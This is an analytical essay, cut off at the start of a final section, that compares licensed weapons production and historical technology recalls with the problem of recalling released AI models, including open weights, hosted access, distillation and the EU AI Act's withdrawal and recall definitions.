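# Recalling released AI models: what licensed production shows about technology that cannot be taken back

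## What licensed production transfers, and what recall means

In licensed production, one company or state (the licensee) makes a product with the permission and technical help of another (the licensor), which owns the design. The licensor can end the licence, but it cannot take back the knowledge it has already handed over.

*Multiplying the Sources*, a chapter on the manufacture of military rifles and similar weapons in the 2007 yearbook of the research group Small Arms Survey, states, "Production know-how, once transferred, cannot be retrieved." This gives licensees a reason to prefer a licence to buying finished weapons, because the technology stays in the country even if the licensor's government turns hostile. It also creates a risk for other states, because a government may approve a licence in peacetime and find, when a conflict starts, that cancelling it makes little difference.

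AI developers face a similar question. Some publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. If a release goes badly, politicians and researchers may ask for the model back. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Senator Richard Blumenthal were already discussing mechanisms for recalling dangerous AI models from the market. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to AI incidents, mentions the hearing as background. What a recall could mean depends on what the developer gave out, and the older trade in production licences is useful for examining each part of that separately.

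### What a production licence hands over

*Successful Technology Licensing* (2015), a manual from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), defines a licence as the owner's consent to the use of intellectual property in exchange for money or something else of value. Some licences grant only this consent. For example, a company may pay to use a patent it already understands, and neither side sends engineers to the other.

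Licences to make weapons usually come with much more than permission to manufacture. The Small Arms Survey lists blueprints, technical drawings, parts lists and manuals. The licensor may also supply machinery, from a few machine tools to an entire production line, and component parts for the licensee to assemble. Its engineers may train the licensee's staff, discuss problems with them or let them watch a working line. In a "turn-key" project, the most complete version, the licensor hands over a whole plant that already runs to an agreed standard.

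How much of this the licensee receives depends on the contract. A licence can cap the years of production or the number of units, and can limit where the finished goods go. It can also restrict the licensee to assembling kits or making certain components. A licensee that only assembles imported parts presumably learns less than one that makes every part itself.

The factory gains know-how, which is the information and skill needed to make the product, as distinct from the legal right to make it. WIPO includes expertise, skilled craftsmanship, the ability to train others and an understanding of how something works. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. For that reason, WIPO warns negotiators not to confuse licensing with technology transfer. Two parties can sign a licence without transferring any technology. The transfer happens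 when the licensee learns to use the technology, adapt it and, where possible, improve it. Ending the contract cancels the licensor's consent, but the licensee keeps what it has learned.

The legal permission has no physical form to return, and it lapses when the licence ends. A licensor can get documents back, and the law sometimes requires their return. *Terminating Licences of IP Rights* (2024), a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, explains that in Taiwan a licensee must normally stop using the rights when the licence expires, though the licensor may allow a period for selling existing stock, usually no longer than six months. The licensee must still keep information confidential and return or destroy documents after the licence ends. Returning a drawing does not prove that the licensee kept no copy.

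A licensee can send back machine tools and unused parts, but the licensor may no longer own them. The Survey describes licensors transferring equipment by sale or gift, and a licensor that has sold a lathe would normally have to buy it back. Training cannot be returned, because an engineer who has learned to make a rifle barrel will still know how, even after promising to keep the method secret.

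### What an AI developer hands over

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers. Its behaviour depends largely on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Training a leading AI model costs much more than running it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on one's own premises took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Smaller models can run on a personal computer. A recipient of a model's weights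 therefore avoids most of the cost of making the model but still needs machines to run it.

Developers hand out four rather different things.

Hosted access is the most limited form of release. The user sends a request over a network, the developer's or a partner's servers run the model, and the user receives only the answer. A model offered this way is called a hosted model, and its weights never leave the servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host can do after release: monitor use, limit how fast requests come in, detect and investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy.

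Outputs are the text, code and images that users receive, and users keep them after access ends. Training another model on these outputs can give it some of the original model's abilities, a process called distillation.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identify five properties that distinguish such models: broader access, greater freedom to customise, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and its inability to monitor or moderate use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adopts the same list. The inability to rescind access is the AI counterpart of the Survey's remark about know-how, though Kapoor and colleagues reached it from the properties of files, without discussing rifles.

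The fourth thing is the method of making the model: the training data, the code, the recipes that record the developer's steps in order, and its staff's experience. A developer can publish the weights without sharing any of this. Anyone who has the weights can still use the model and train it further. But as *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out, an organisation that wants to rebuild the model with a different data mixture or design needs materials that the developer may never have released.

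Developers have many options between keeping everything private and publishing everything. Bengio and colleagues describe a range that includes access through other software, permission to adapt a hosted model, downloadable weights alone, and weights with data and code. Developers can also use staged release, widening access in steps and making a decision before each one.

Licensed production and the release of AI models do not correspond exactly. The comparison below pairs items more by what would happen if the provider asked for them back than by what they do.

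| Under a production licence | Can it go back? | Nearest AI counterpart | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal permission to manufacture | It lapses; there is nothing to return | Model licence or terms of use | It lapses; there is nothing to return |
| Continuing supply of parts | Shipments can stop; unused parts can go back | Hosted access | The host can end it; there is nothing to return |
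| Drawings and manuals | Yes, but copies may remain | Model weights | A holder can delete the file, but copies may remain |
| Machine tools | Yes, though the licensor may have to buy them | Computers that run the model | Usually the holder's own, or rented |
| Products already made | Unsold stock can; sold goods have new owners | Outputs | Users keep what they have saved |
| Training by engineers | No | Methods of training a model | Developers often withhold them; learned methods cannot go back |

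The comparison fits worst in the row with the weights. A factory that has drawings still needs to do a great deal of work before it can make a rifle, but weights are already the working product, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. Publishing weights therefore gives away more of the product than a production licence does. It gives away less of the knowledge needed to make one, because a rifle factory that has mastered its licence knows how rifles are made, while someone who has downloaded a model may not know how to train one.

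### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and is any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. The EU amended other definitions in Article 3 in 2026, but these two are unchanged in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page.

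Both definitions classify a measure as a recall by its aim. A provider could therefore carry out a recall in the legal sense without bringing back a single copy, and many copies could still be running.

The terms in the Act's definition of recall also limit its reach. The definition covers only systems that deployers have received, and a "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that has built a downloaded model into its customer service is a deployer, but a hobbyist who runs the same model at home is not. The definition also covers only AI *systems*, which the glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. A bare file of weights is closer to a model. The Act distinguishes between the two. Its definitions of "provider" and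 "placing on the market" name general-purpose AI models alongside systems, but its definitions of withdrawal and recall do not.

If a developer cuts off its business customers' access to a hosted model, it has disabled the use of something they already had. That sounds like a recall under the Act, even though none of those customers held a copy. A distinction based on possession is more useful for comparing AI with rifles and aircraft. Under that distinction, *withdrawal* means ending further supply of a product or ending access to a hosted model, and *recall* means getting back, deleting or disabling copies that others already hold.

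### Five aims of a recall

Even with that line in place, two people who both call for a recall may want different things. There are at least five aims they could have in mind:

1. Stopping new supply, so that nobody else receives the product or the model.
2. Deleting copies that others already hold.
3. Stopping use, whether or not the user still has a copy.
4. Stopping onward transfer from a holder to someone else.
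5. Removing an ability that someone has learned.

Stopping new supply is the aim of recall closest to ordinary withdrawal. A licensor stops shipping parts and sending engineers. A developer closes hosted access, or removes the download link and asks other sites to remove the file too. Removing a file from a site that distributes it is called a takedown. Kapoor and colleagues write that a developer working with the sites that share its weights can stop further access but cannot revoke existing copies.

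Deleting those copies requires access to other people's filing cabinets and disks. Lawyers try to secure deletion through a contractual duty to return or destroy documents, which Winkler Partners describe, but compliance is hard to prove. A licensor can count the drawings that are returned, but not photocopies it never knew about. Similarly, a download counter doesn't show what each downloader did with the file afterwards.

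A licensee can stop using a technology while keeping its copy. For example, a former licensee may own a full set of machines but have no right to run them for that product. With a hosted model, supply and use are hard to separate because the host's servers deliver each answer afresh, which also lets the host act in small steps. *Deployment Corrections* uses its title as the name for the measures a developer can take after release. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists that paper's five categories: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often they can reach the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on certain uses, and shutdown, which is the only one that removes the model for everybody.

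Many people who use an open-weight model never download it but access it through a company that runs it for them. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies dedicated to hosting models know which models their customers are using, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. The developer has no such intermediary when someone runs the weights on a machine at home.

Preventing onward transfer is a separate aim, because a licensor may be content for a licensee to make rifles for its own army but object strongly if the licensee passes the blueprints to a neighbour. Many licences forbid such retransfer, though the Small Arms Survey judges it hard to control in practice. The Survey also treats exporting finished weapons as a different problem from exporting the means to make them. That distinction largely disappears with model weights, because anyone who passes on the file passes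 on both the product and the means of copying it.

The last aim has the least to do with objects. An engineer keeps a skill after returning the drawings, and a model trained on another model's outputs keeps what it learned after the other model's weights are gone. The ability can also spread beyond whoever first acquired it. WIPO's list of know-how includes the capability to train, so workers taught by the licensor's engineers can teach people with whom the licensor has never had a contract.

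## Why production continues after a licence ends

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union licensed its allies to make the Kalashnikov assault rifle. Several were still making it long after Russia, which inherited the design, said their licences had run out.

The Soviet Union attached conditions to its production licences. According to the Small Arms Survey, it gave them only to its closest allies, and a prospective licensee first had to buy a large number of the same weapon ready-made. The two governments then recorded the licence in an exchange of letters attached to a military cooperation agreement. Most licensees paid no royalties, but they could produce only for their own needs and had to get Soviet permission to export to a third country or modernise the weapon. A licence could also have a time limit, which Petosevic's *Russia to Defend Kalashnikov Rights*, a short note from a law firm,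 gives as 25 years.

During the licence term, the licensee installs machines, trains people to use them and learns through practice how to make rifles that work. After 25 years, some of the staff will have spent most of their careers at the plant.

Then the term expires, or the two governments fall out. Nothing need change at the factory that day. The machines, drawings and workers are where they were, and the licensee's own army still wants rifles. The factory has lost the licensor's consent, which it needed for legal reasons but never for technical ones. (A factory that still relies on the licensor's parts or engineers is in a weaker position, because the licensor can withhold those.)

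Bulgaria kept making Kalashnikov rifles after its licence ended. According to Modern Firearms' *Arsenal AK assault rifles (Bulgaria)*, the Bulgarians kept to an older version of the rifle, with a machined receiver (the housing for the working parts), even after the Soviet Union introduced a stamped-steel version in 1959. For a couple of decades they also made a licensed variant of the newer AK-74. The Survey, relying on a Bulgarian newspaper, puts the end of Bulgaria's Kalashnikov licence at around 1999. The manufacturer, Arsenal, was extending its range at about that time. It dropped the AK-74 variant because demand for that rifle's ammunition had fallen outside Russia, not because the licence had ended.

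A 25-year licence that expired in 1999 would have begun in about 1974, but Bulgaria was making Kalashnikovs well before then. The licence that expired may have been a later one or a renewal, or the 25-year term may not have applied to Bulgaria.

The Soviet Union treated these licences as a way to strengthen allies and did not much mind who earned money from the rifles. That changed after 1991, when the Russian army bought fewer weapons and Russia's arms factories came to depend on exports. Their former licensees were selling much the same rifle for less. In 2003 the Bulgarians won an American contract to supply 40,000 Kalashnikovs to the new Iraqi army, at about $65 each according to the Survey. *Targeted marketing*, an Associated Press report (Nicholson, 2004), put the Bulgarian price at about $100 and the Russian price at $500 to $1,000.

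### Counting the cases

To find out how common unlicensed production was worldwide, the Survey searched open sources up to the end of August 2006 and listed cases in which one country was making military small arms or light weapons that another had designed. The products included pistols, rifles, machine guns, portable missiles and ammunition. The Survey classed a case as licensed only if a source used the word "licensed" or "licence", as unlicensed only if a source used an explicit term such as "unauthorized copy", and otherwise as unclear. It found 212 cases, in which 17 countries owned the original technology and 52 acquired it.

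| Origin of the design | Licensed | Unlicensed | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union or Russia | 22 | 33 | 27 | 82 |
| All other countries (by subtraction) | 99 | 18 | 13 | 130 |
| All designs | 121 | 51 | 40 | 212 |

About three-quarters of the cases outside the Soviet family had a clear licence, compared with just over a quarter of those within it. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Survey gives the number of licensed non-Soviet cases as 96 instead of 99, without explaining the difference. China was the most frequent unlicensed producer, with 17 of the 51 unlicensed cases, and only one of its 24 cases clearly had a licence.

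The unlicensed group includes both factories whose licences had lapsed and factories that never had one and worked from a captured or purchased specimen, and the Survey does not give the number of each. The count also covers only production still going on in 2006, so it leaves out licensees that had stopped when their licences expired. The figure of 51 out of 212 therefore shows that a good deal of production went on without a licence, but not how often licensees carry on after their licences end. The data are also twenty years old, too old to show who makes what today.

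Another weakness of the labels is that they depend on what other people wrote, and for Soviet designs much of that originated with Russia, which had an interest in the answer. The Survey attributes the claim that most Soviet licences had expired to the Russian government, and an outsider would find it hard to check. *Beyond the Kalashnikov* (Pyadushkin, Haug and Matveeva, 2003), an earlier study from the same research group, reports that the Soviet Union often transferred production documents without properly recording or accounting for them. This is hard to reconcile with the later chapter's description of letters and precise conditions, and it means that the records needed to settle some of these disputes may not exist.

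Accounts conflict on whether China makes Kalashnikovs under licence. Pyadushkin and colleagues write that China had begun paying royalties on the rifle after lawsuits. Four years later the Survey described one Chinese version as a copy made without a licence. The trade site Army Technology, reporting Vladimir Putin's complaints about unlicensed Bulgarian production, states that China is the only country with a valid licence for the rifle. That is difficult to reconcile with the licence Venezuela had obtained by 2006 to make a newer Kalashnikov model, which was limited to ten years and 25,000 rifles a year.

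These disputes are mostly about whether production was legal. Nobody involved denies that the factories kept working, which is enough to support the claim that know-how cannot be retrieved. But the legal question matters for choosing examples, because a factory whose licence had not expired is not evidence of what happens after expiry.

### Shoulder-fired missiles

For one type of weapon, the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, the Survey does give both the number of countries that received licences and the number that carried on producing. These missiles are far more complex than rifles because they have to steer themselves to an aircraft. The chapter lists nine countries to which the Soviet Union had granted production licences. Six of them (Bulgaria, China, Egypt, North Korea, Poland and Romania) were still producing the missiles although their licences had expired. The exceptions were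 the Czech Republic, Pakistan and Vietnam.

The count of six out of nine may be too high, because Pyadushkin and colleagues give a different history for one of the missiles, the Strela-2. They report that the Soviet Union licensed it to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, while China, Egypt and Pakistan made it without a licence. The two lists may not cover the same missiles, so both could be right. But if China and Egypt never had a licence, they are examples of copying, which leaves only four countries that continued production after a licence expired.

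The three exceptions are also unclear. According to the Survey, China probably licensed Pakistan to make the same Soviet missile, in which case Pakistan may have found another licensor. Vietnam signed an agreement in 2001 to produce a newer Russian missile, the Igla, so its licence may still have been valid. The chapter gives no reason why production ended in the Czech Republic, which may have respected the licence, lacked customers or stopped for some other reason. On this evidence, several countries kept making a complex missile after their licences ended, but the exact fraction deserves little weight.

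Four other countries owned shoulder-fired missile technology in 2006 and had transferred it to six more: China, France, Sweden and the United States were the owners. Outside the Soviet family, by contrast, the Survey found no case of unlicensed production and one unclear case, Pakistan's production of a Swedish model. Its explanation is that such missiles are difficult and expensive to copy from a specimen, so a country that wants to make them needs an owner willing to share the technology, and the owners had agreed to share very little.

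This finding limits the argument about irrevocability but does not contradict it. Complexity seems to have protected owners who kept their technology private. It protected the Soviet Union and Russia much less, because their licensees had already received help with the difficult part. Similarly, the cost and difficulty of training an AI model protect its developer only as long as the weights stay private.

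Even before a transfer, technology may have been less well protected than it looked in 2006. In *Transfer of Defense Technologies*, a paper commissioned by a United Nations research institute, Kozyulin states that Iranian manufacturers had set up domestic production of the American Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile, as part of a programme of reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how to make it). Iran also made its own versions of two American anti-tank missiles. If Kozyulin is right about the Stinger, either the Survey missed a case or its finding later went out of date. But he gives no source, and he warns in the same paper that Iranian media persistently exaggerate what the country's weapons can do.

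### Redesigned weapons and new recipients

A licensee can also keep producing by changing the weapon slightly, renaming it and arguing that it is now the licensee's own design rather than the licensed product. The Survey calls this a common method. Croatia, for example, produced a rifle that drew heavily on the Israeli Galil series but reportedly had some local changes, such as a doubled optical sight.

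The investigative journalism network OCCRP reported a dispute over Bulgarian-made rifles in *Kalashnikovs Used in Paris Terror Attacks ‘Were Made in Bulgaria’* (2015). A former head of Izhmash, the Russian manufacturer of the Kalashnikov, called continued Bulgarian production "piracy" under licences that had long expired. The chief executive of Arsenal, the Bulgarian manufacturer, replied that his company made modern weapons, based on the Russian rifle but with many improvements, under its own patent and licence.

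At least some of the changes were real. Arsenal made a version that fires standard NATO ammunition, which the original Kalashnikov does not. A licensor must prove its case against the rifle the factory makes now, which may differ in many details from the one it licensed decades earlier. Maxim Pyadushkin, the lead researcher of the 2003 study, told Nicholson that because other countries made the rifle in modified form, it was "virtually impossible" to show a violation of Kalashnikov's rights.

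A country that has made one weapon under licence can later make a close lookalike of another without a licence. Mexico had been one of 15 countries licensed to make the G3, a rifle from the German company Heckler & Koch. In 2005 it announced that it would produce the company's newer G36 under licence. The programme involved a $45 million government investment and the purchase of German machinery for $27 million. The army then estimated that it could research, develop and produce its own rifle for $4.4 million, and it dropped the German plan. The Survey found that the Mexican rifle looked almost exactly like a G36, apart from features such as the sights, the stock and the position of the cocking handle. Heckler & Koch confirmed in January 2007 that Mexico had no licence for it. The company was checking whether the firing mechanism contained copied elements and had not said what it would do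 if it did. Mexico's factories had experience from their earlier work on the G3, but how much this helped is not known.

The technology also spreads to countries the original owner never dealt with, with or without the owner's permission. The Soviet Union allowed Bulgaria to pass production licences for Kalashnikov rifles on to Algeria and Tanzania, and allowed Hungary to do the same for Malta and Mozambique. China made an unlicensed copy of the American M16 rifle, and Iran then made an unlicensed copy of the Chinese version.

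Some licences in the Survey's list came from a country that had no licence itself. China copied a Kalashnikov and a Soviet heavy machine gun without permission, then licensed Bangladesh to make the rifle and Pakistan to make the machine gun. Bangladesh and Pakistan could presumably say in good faith that they held a licence, and a count like the Survey's can include their production as licensed.

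Kozyulin describes a factory in an unnamed African country whose website advertised four weapons that appeared to be Soviet, Czech and German designs under local names. As far as he knew, none of the three original owners had transferred the technology to that country. The website credited a third country's machinery. This kind of spread complicates any recall, because the original owner has to trace the chain of transfers before it can ask anyone to stop. Even a complete settlement between Russia and Bulgaria would not bind a factory in Bangladesh that learned from China.

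### Russia's attempts to reassert its rights

Russia first sought patents, but did so late. An official of Rosoboronexport, the state arms exporter, told Nicholson that it had been impossible to register a patent in the 1940s, and that by 2004 the original invention was too old for one. Izhmash could patent only its own later changes to the design. From 1997 it obtained patents covering 14 countries. It also applied in Bulgaria, but said it was still waiting for approval at the time of the Survey's chapter.

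Izhmash also went to court. Pyadushkin and colleagues report that China, Turkey and Slovenia started paying royalties after numerous lawsuits, and that the company was planning to sue for royalties from Bulgaria and Egypt.

Meanwhile the Russian government opened talks with former Soviet licensees, including all those in Eastern Europe. The Survey reports that they generally agreed to pay royalties but refused to make their exports depend on Russian permission, because they thought this would give Russia, a competitor, an unfair commercial advantage. Yet control over exports had been the most important condition of the original Soviet licences, most of which had required no royalties. A royalty agreement also doesn't stop production, and if anything makes it legitimate again.

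Russia tried to present unlicensed production as a security problem. At a United Nations conference on the illicit arms trade in 2006, it called for a complete end to the production of small arms under expired licences or without a licence, arguing that this was one of the sources of weapons for illegal markets. Mikhail Kalashnikov, the rifle's designer, supported the campaign in person. The Survey doubted the argument. A factory that pays its royalties can still sell to dangerous recipients. The Survey accepted that enforcing intellectual property rights could reduce the number of weapons produced, but thought this would do little to keep technology and weapons from such recipients, and that export controls would do far more.

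Russian estimates of the damage varied widely. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said Russia was losing "billions of dollars" from Bulgarian production, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia accuses Bulgaria over illegal Kalashnikov sales* (2006). A year later, Izhmash officials put their losses at $360 million a year, according to an Agence France-Presse report in the newspaper Dawn. Hausman, writing in a firearms magazine in about 2005, gave a figure of around $100 million.

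The Izhmash figure is worth taking apart. The same news report says that the world produced about a million Kalashnikov-type rifles a year, of which Russia made 100,000, and that a Russian one cost about $400 on average. Multiply the 900,000 foreign rifles by $400 and the result is exactly $360 million. If that is how Izhmash reached its figure, it assumed that every buyer of a foreign rifle would otherwise have bought a Russian one at the Russian price, although a similar Chinese rifle could cost as little as $80. The 900,000 is doubtful too. The Survey estimated that all the countries working from other countries' designs, licensed or not, together made 530,000 to 580,000 military rifles a year, and that includes rifles with no connection to the Kalashnikov. (This is also a rough number. The researchers took average output per licence from ten licensee countries and multiplied it by 55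 cases.)

Kozyulin's statement that only one Kalashnikov in ten has a legal origin seems to rest on similar reasoning. One in ten is roughly Russia's share of world production, so he seems to count every rifle from a foreign factory as counterfeit, even when the factory has a valid licence.

The dispute was still going in February 2013, when the head of Rosoboronexport said that relations over intellectual property had improved but that Bulgaria was still using Russian designs illegally, according to the Bulgarian news site Novinite. Two years later the Russian Defence Ministry was building a system to track Russian military inventions and preparing legal claims against unlicensed manufacturers. The Moscow Times' *Russia Takes Aim at Foreign AK-47 Fakers* (2015) notes that these manufacturers often used Soviet-era plants in former allied countries. A ministry official, Oleg Vashchenko, conceded,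 "Of course, we can't scream that they were stolen from us." The article adds that American gun owners could still buy copies from Bulgaria, Poland, Romania, Serbia and China after the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian manufacturer in 2014.

By December 2019 Rostec, a Russian state defence corporation, had counted more than 500 cases of unauthorised copying over 17 years. Rostec is the only source for this total, which covers aircraft engines and air defence systems as well as rifles, so it isn't comparable with the Survey's 33. In TASS's *Russian weapons were illegally copied 500 times abroad over 17 years*, Rostec's head of intellectual property projects, Yevgeny Livadny, said that even when Russia identified a copy, it had nothing to present in court because its defence companies had registered no patents abroad. That conflicts with Izhmash's patents in 14 countries. He may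 have been speaking loosely, or those patents may have lapsed or never covered what the copiers were making.

Livadny complained most specifically about China, but Russia had not stopped selling it arms. Asia Times' *Chinese tech theft frustrates Russians* (2019) notes that Russia supplied 70 per cent of China's arms imports between 2014 and 2018.

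## What a licensor can still withhold

A licensor cannot take back what it has taught, but it rarely hands everything over at once. While a project is under way, it can withdraw its engineers, stop supplying parts, and withhold unsent drawings and future improvements. How much this harms the licensee depends on what the licensee still lacks.

In *The Role of Intangible Transfer of Technology*, a paper on controlling missile exports, Airbus export adviser Idiart describes how governments moved their export controls from finished systems to equipment, then to components and finally to technology. Idiart argues that a country becomes truly independent of its suppliers when it knows how to produce the basic parts and especially how to design complex systems. A manufacturer can build someone else's aircraft well without being able to make the engine or design a successor.

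Cutting off help can therefore delay a recipient or leave it unable to do the job at all. Measuring the delay requires guessing how fast the work would have gone with the help, which nobody can observe. Loss of ability is easier to check, since one can see whether the recipient ends up making the product.

### The Soviet recall from China

In August 1958 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build or expand 47 industrial plants. According to *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, a history written from the Soviet side, China was to receive surveys, plant designs, equipment, instruments, and special materials for equipment it would make itself. Soviet specialists would help with installation, and the Soviet side would also provide some designs that China could build from again. At about that time 2,419 Soviet specialists were working in China and several thousand Chinese students were in the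 Soviet Union, according to the Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*.

Nuclear research had been part of this help since 1955, when the Soviet Union agreed to help design and build a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), supply the fuel and train Chinese physicists (Shen and Xia 2012). In May 1957 the Soviet scientist Evgeny Vorobyev arrived in Beijing with about a dozen specialists. They taught Chinese staff to work with enriched uranium and plutonium, wrote course materials and supervised experiments on the reactor. According to a man who headed the institute in the 1950s, it had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev came and 6,000 when he left in November 1959, though the larger number presumably includes many people who were not physicists.

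The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb as well. Shen and Xia recount that he broke this promise in June 1959. By August 1960 he had recalled every Soviet specialist working on the Chinese weapons programme.

The wider recall began on 18 July 1960. In a note to the Chinese foreign ministry, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) complained that Chinese officials had pressed political literature on the experts, spied on them, ignored their advice and even burned some of their technical recommendations. It added that Moscow had offered to bring the experts home in 1956–57 and in 1958, and that China had asked for them to stay both times. The embassy mentioned these offers to show that the Soviet Union had never forced its experts on anyone. China's requests are also fairly good evidence that the Chinese thought they still needed the experts.

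Khrushchev wrote to East Germany's ruling party on the same day that about 1,500 specialists were then in China (*Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, 1960). China's People's Daily gave a slightly lower count of 1,390 experts in a December 1963 editorial quoted by Taiwan Today, and reported that 343 contracts had been torn up and 257 joint scientific and technical projects annulled.

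The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, said that the recall had seriously upset the national economic plan, and he mentioned the loss of important equipment as well as people. But in the same speech, which the party journal Hongqi (1965) reported, he also blamed three years of natural disasters and some "shortcomings and mistakes in our work". Those mistakes included the Great Leap Forward, the party's drive to industrialise quickly, which had collapsed into famine by then. No one can say how much of the economic damage came from the recall, and the Chinese government had good reason to exaggerate the Soviet share.

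China had a licence for the Tu-16, a Soviet jet bomber, and in 1959 a Chinese factory flew one that it had assembled from Soviet parts. The first bomber built from Chinese parts flew nine years later, in 1968, though in the meantime China had also moved the programme from Harbin to Xi'an, about 1,800 kilometres away. The Soviet Union licensed the MiG-21 fighter to China in 1961, after the recall, but the technical documents arrived incomplete. Chinese engineers took the sample aircraft apart to fill in what was missing, and flew their own version, the J-7, in 1966. Missing parts and documents delayed China by years, but it went on to build large numbers of both aircraft.

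The nuclear case is clearer still. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined it in a 1995 article on how much of bomb-making is skill that nobody can write down, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). As far as they could establish, nobody on the Chinese project had worked directly on a Soviet or Western bomb design. Two Soviet weapons designers had been in China, but their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The two men shredded their papers when they left in 1960, but the Chinese could still read the shreds, which held useful data on implosion (using explosives to squeeze the bomb's core until a chain reaction starts). The Soviet Union had already handed over the reactor, the cyclotron and design data for a uranium separation plant, and had given thousands of Chinese engineers general training.

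China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, four years after the last Soviet specialists left. Its programme had taken about nine years, compared with three for the United States, four for the Soviet Union and five each for Britain and France. China also had the weakest industry of the five, so the extra years don't show how much the recall delayed it. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, without the Soviet experts, and its three-year interval between the two kinds of bomb was the shortest of the five. The recall may well have delayed the first bomb, but it is hard to find any ability that China lost because of it.

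### Canada and India after the 1974 test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes under a 1956 agreement. India said the explosion was peaceful too. Canada disagreed, suspended nuclear cooperation within days and formally ended it in 1976.

Canada could not get the research reactor back, and India ran it until the end of 2010. But Canada could still influence a power station in Rajasthan, where it was helping India build two reactors of the Canadian CANDU design. These burn natural uranium and use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow down neutrons. The first reactor had been feeding the grid since late 1972. The second was half-built when Canada stopped sending engineers and components.

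Indian engineers finished the second reactor themselves. It reached the grid in November 1980, twelve and a half years after construction began, while the first had taken a little over seven. The difference of about five years is a rough upper limit on the delay Canada caused. Some of that delay arose because India's own heavy-water plants were running late and the station could not start without heavy water. The Soviet Union sold India some, on condition that international inspectors could monitor its use. A supplier gains much less leverage from controlling a critical material when somebody else will sell it.

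India then built more reactors of the same design. It was already building two near Madras, which entered commercial service in 1984 and 1986. Including those two, it had put 14 more units of about this size into operation by 2011. It enlarged the design to 540 megawatts in 2005 and to 700 megawatts in 2021. So Canada's decision delayed one reactor but did not stop India from building others.

Canada could still withhold later improvements. It was already building much larger CANDU reactors in the 1970s, while India stayed with units of about 220 megawatts for another thirty years. Indian operators also lost contact with the designers, and had to manage without them when cracks appeared in a radiation shield of the first Rajasthan reactor in the early 1980s. The reactor ran at reduced power after it returned to service, and it has been shut down since 2004. Money was also short, and India's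 electricity grid could not easily absorb very large units, so not all of this was due to the cut-off. By the time the two countries signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement in 2010, India hardly needed Canada's help to build a reactor.

MacKenzie and Spinardi date the start of India's nuclear weapons effort to about 1964. The head of the programme recalled particular trouble with the initiator, the component that releases a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction. Canada could not withhold that knowledge because it had never supplied it.

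### Russian engines in Chinese fighters

In 1996 Russia licensed a factory in Shenyang, in north-east China, to build 200 Su-27 fighters, known in China as the J-11, for China's own use. Russia shipped the aircraft in kits. The factory was to make a growing share of the airframe, but the engines and radar remained Russian. On paper this was a strong position for a licensor, because Russia had handed over assembly and kept the parts that were hardest to make.

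Kit deliveries stopped in about 2004, when Shenyang had received roughly half of the 200. Accounts differ on who ended them. In one version, China declined the rest because the basic Su-27 no longer met its needs, and in another, Russia broke off the arrangement after discovering that Shenyang was working on its own version. Both could be partly true. The factory carried on with the J-11B, which looked much like the Su-27 but had Chinese radar and electronics and was meant to have a Chinese engine.

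That engine, the WS-10, was not yet reliable, so the first J-11Bs flew with Russian AL-31 engines instead. Jet engines are a good place for a licensor to hold something back. The turbine blades sit in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and they survive because of how the manufacturer casts, cools and coats them. Someone who buys an engine can measure the blades to a hundredth of a millimetre and still not know how to make one that lasts.

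Chinese engines went into production J-11Bs from about 2010, but other new Chinese fighters, including the single-engined J-10, kept using Russian ones until around 2020. China needed Russian engines for some fifteen years after the kits stopped. During that time it could not meet its own need for fighter engines, which shows that a licensee can master an airframe and still depend on the licensor for what goes inside. In hindsight this looks like a long delay, because China did learn to make the engines.

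Russia hardly used this leverage. It kept selling China engines despite the complaints about copying, because it wanted the money. In 2015 it also sold China 24 Su-35s, a much-improved descendant of the Su-27 with a newer engine, which suggests that China still valued Russia's later work. A refusal to sell would have hurt China more in 2008 than in 2020, but it would also have put more pressure on China to find a replacement.

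### Can the skill itself disappear?

In each of these cases the recipient kept working. But people lose skills they stop using, which is the best reason to doubt that transferred know-how is permanent.

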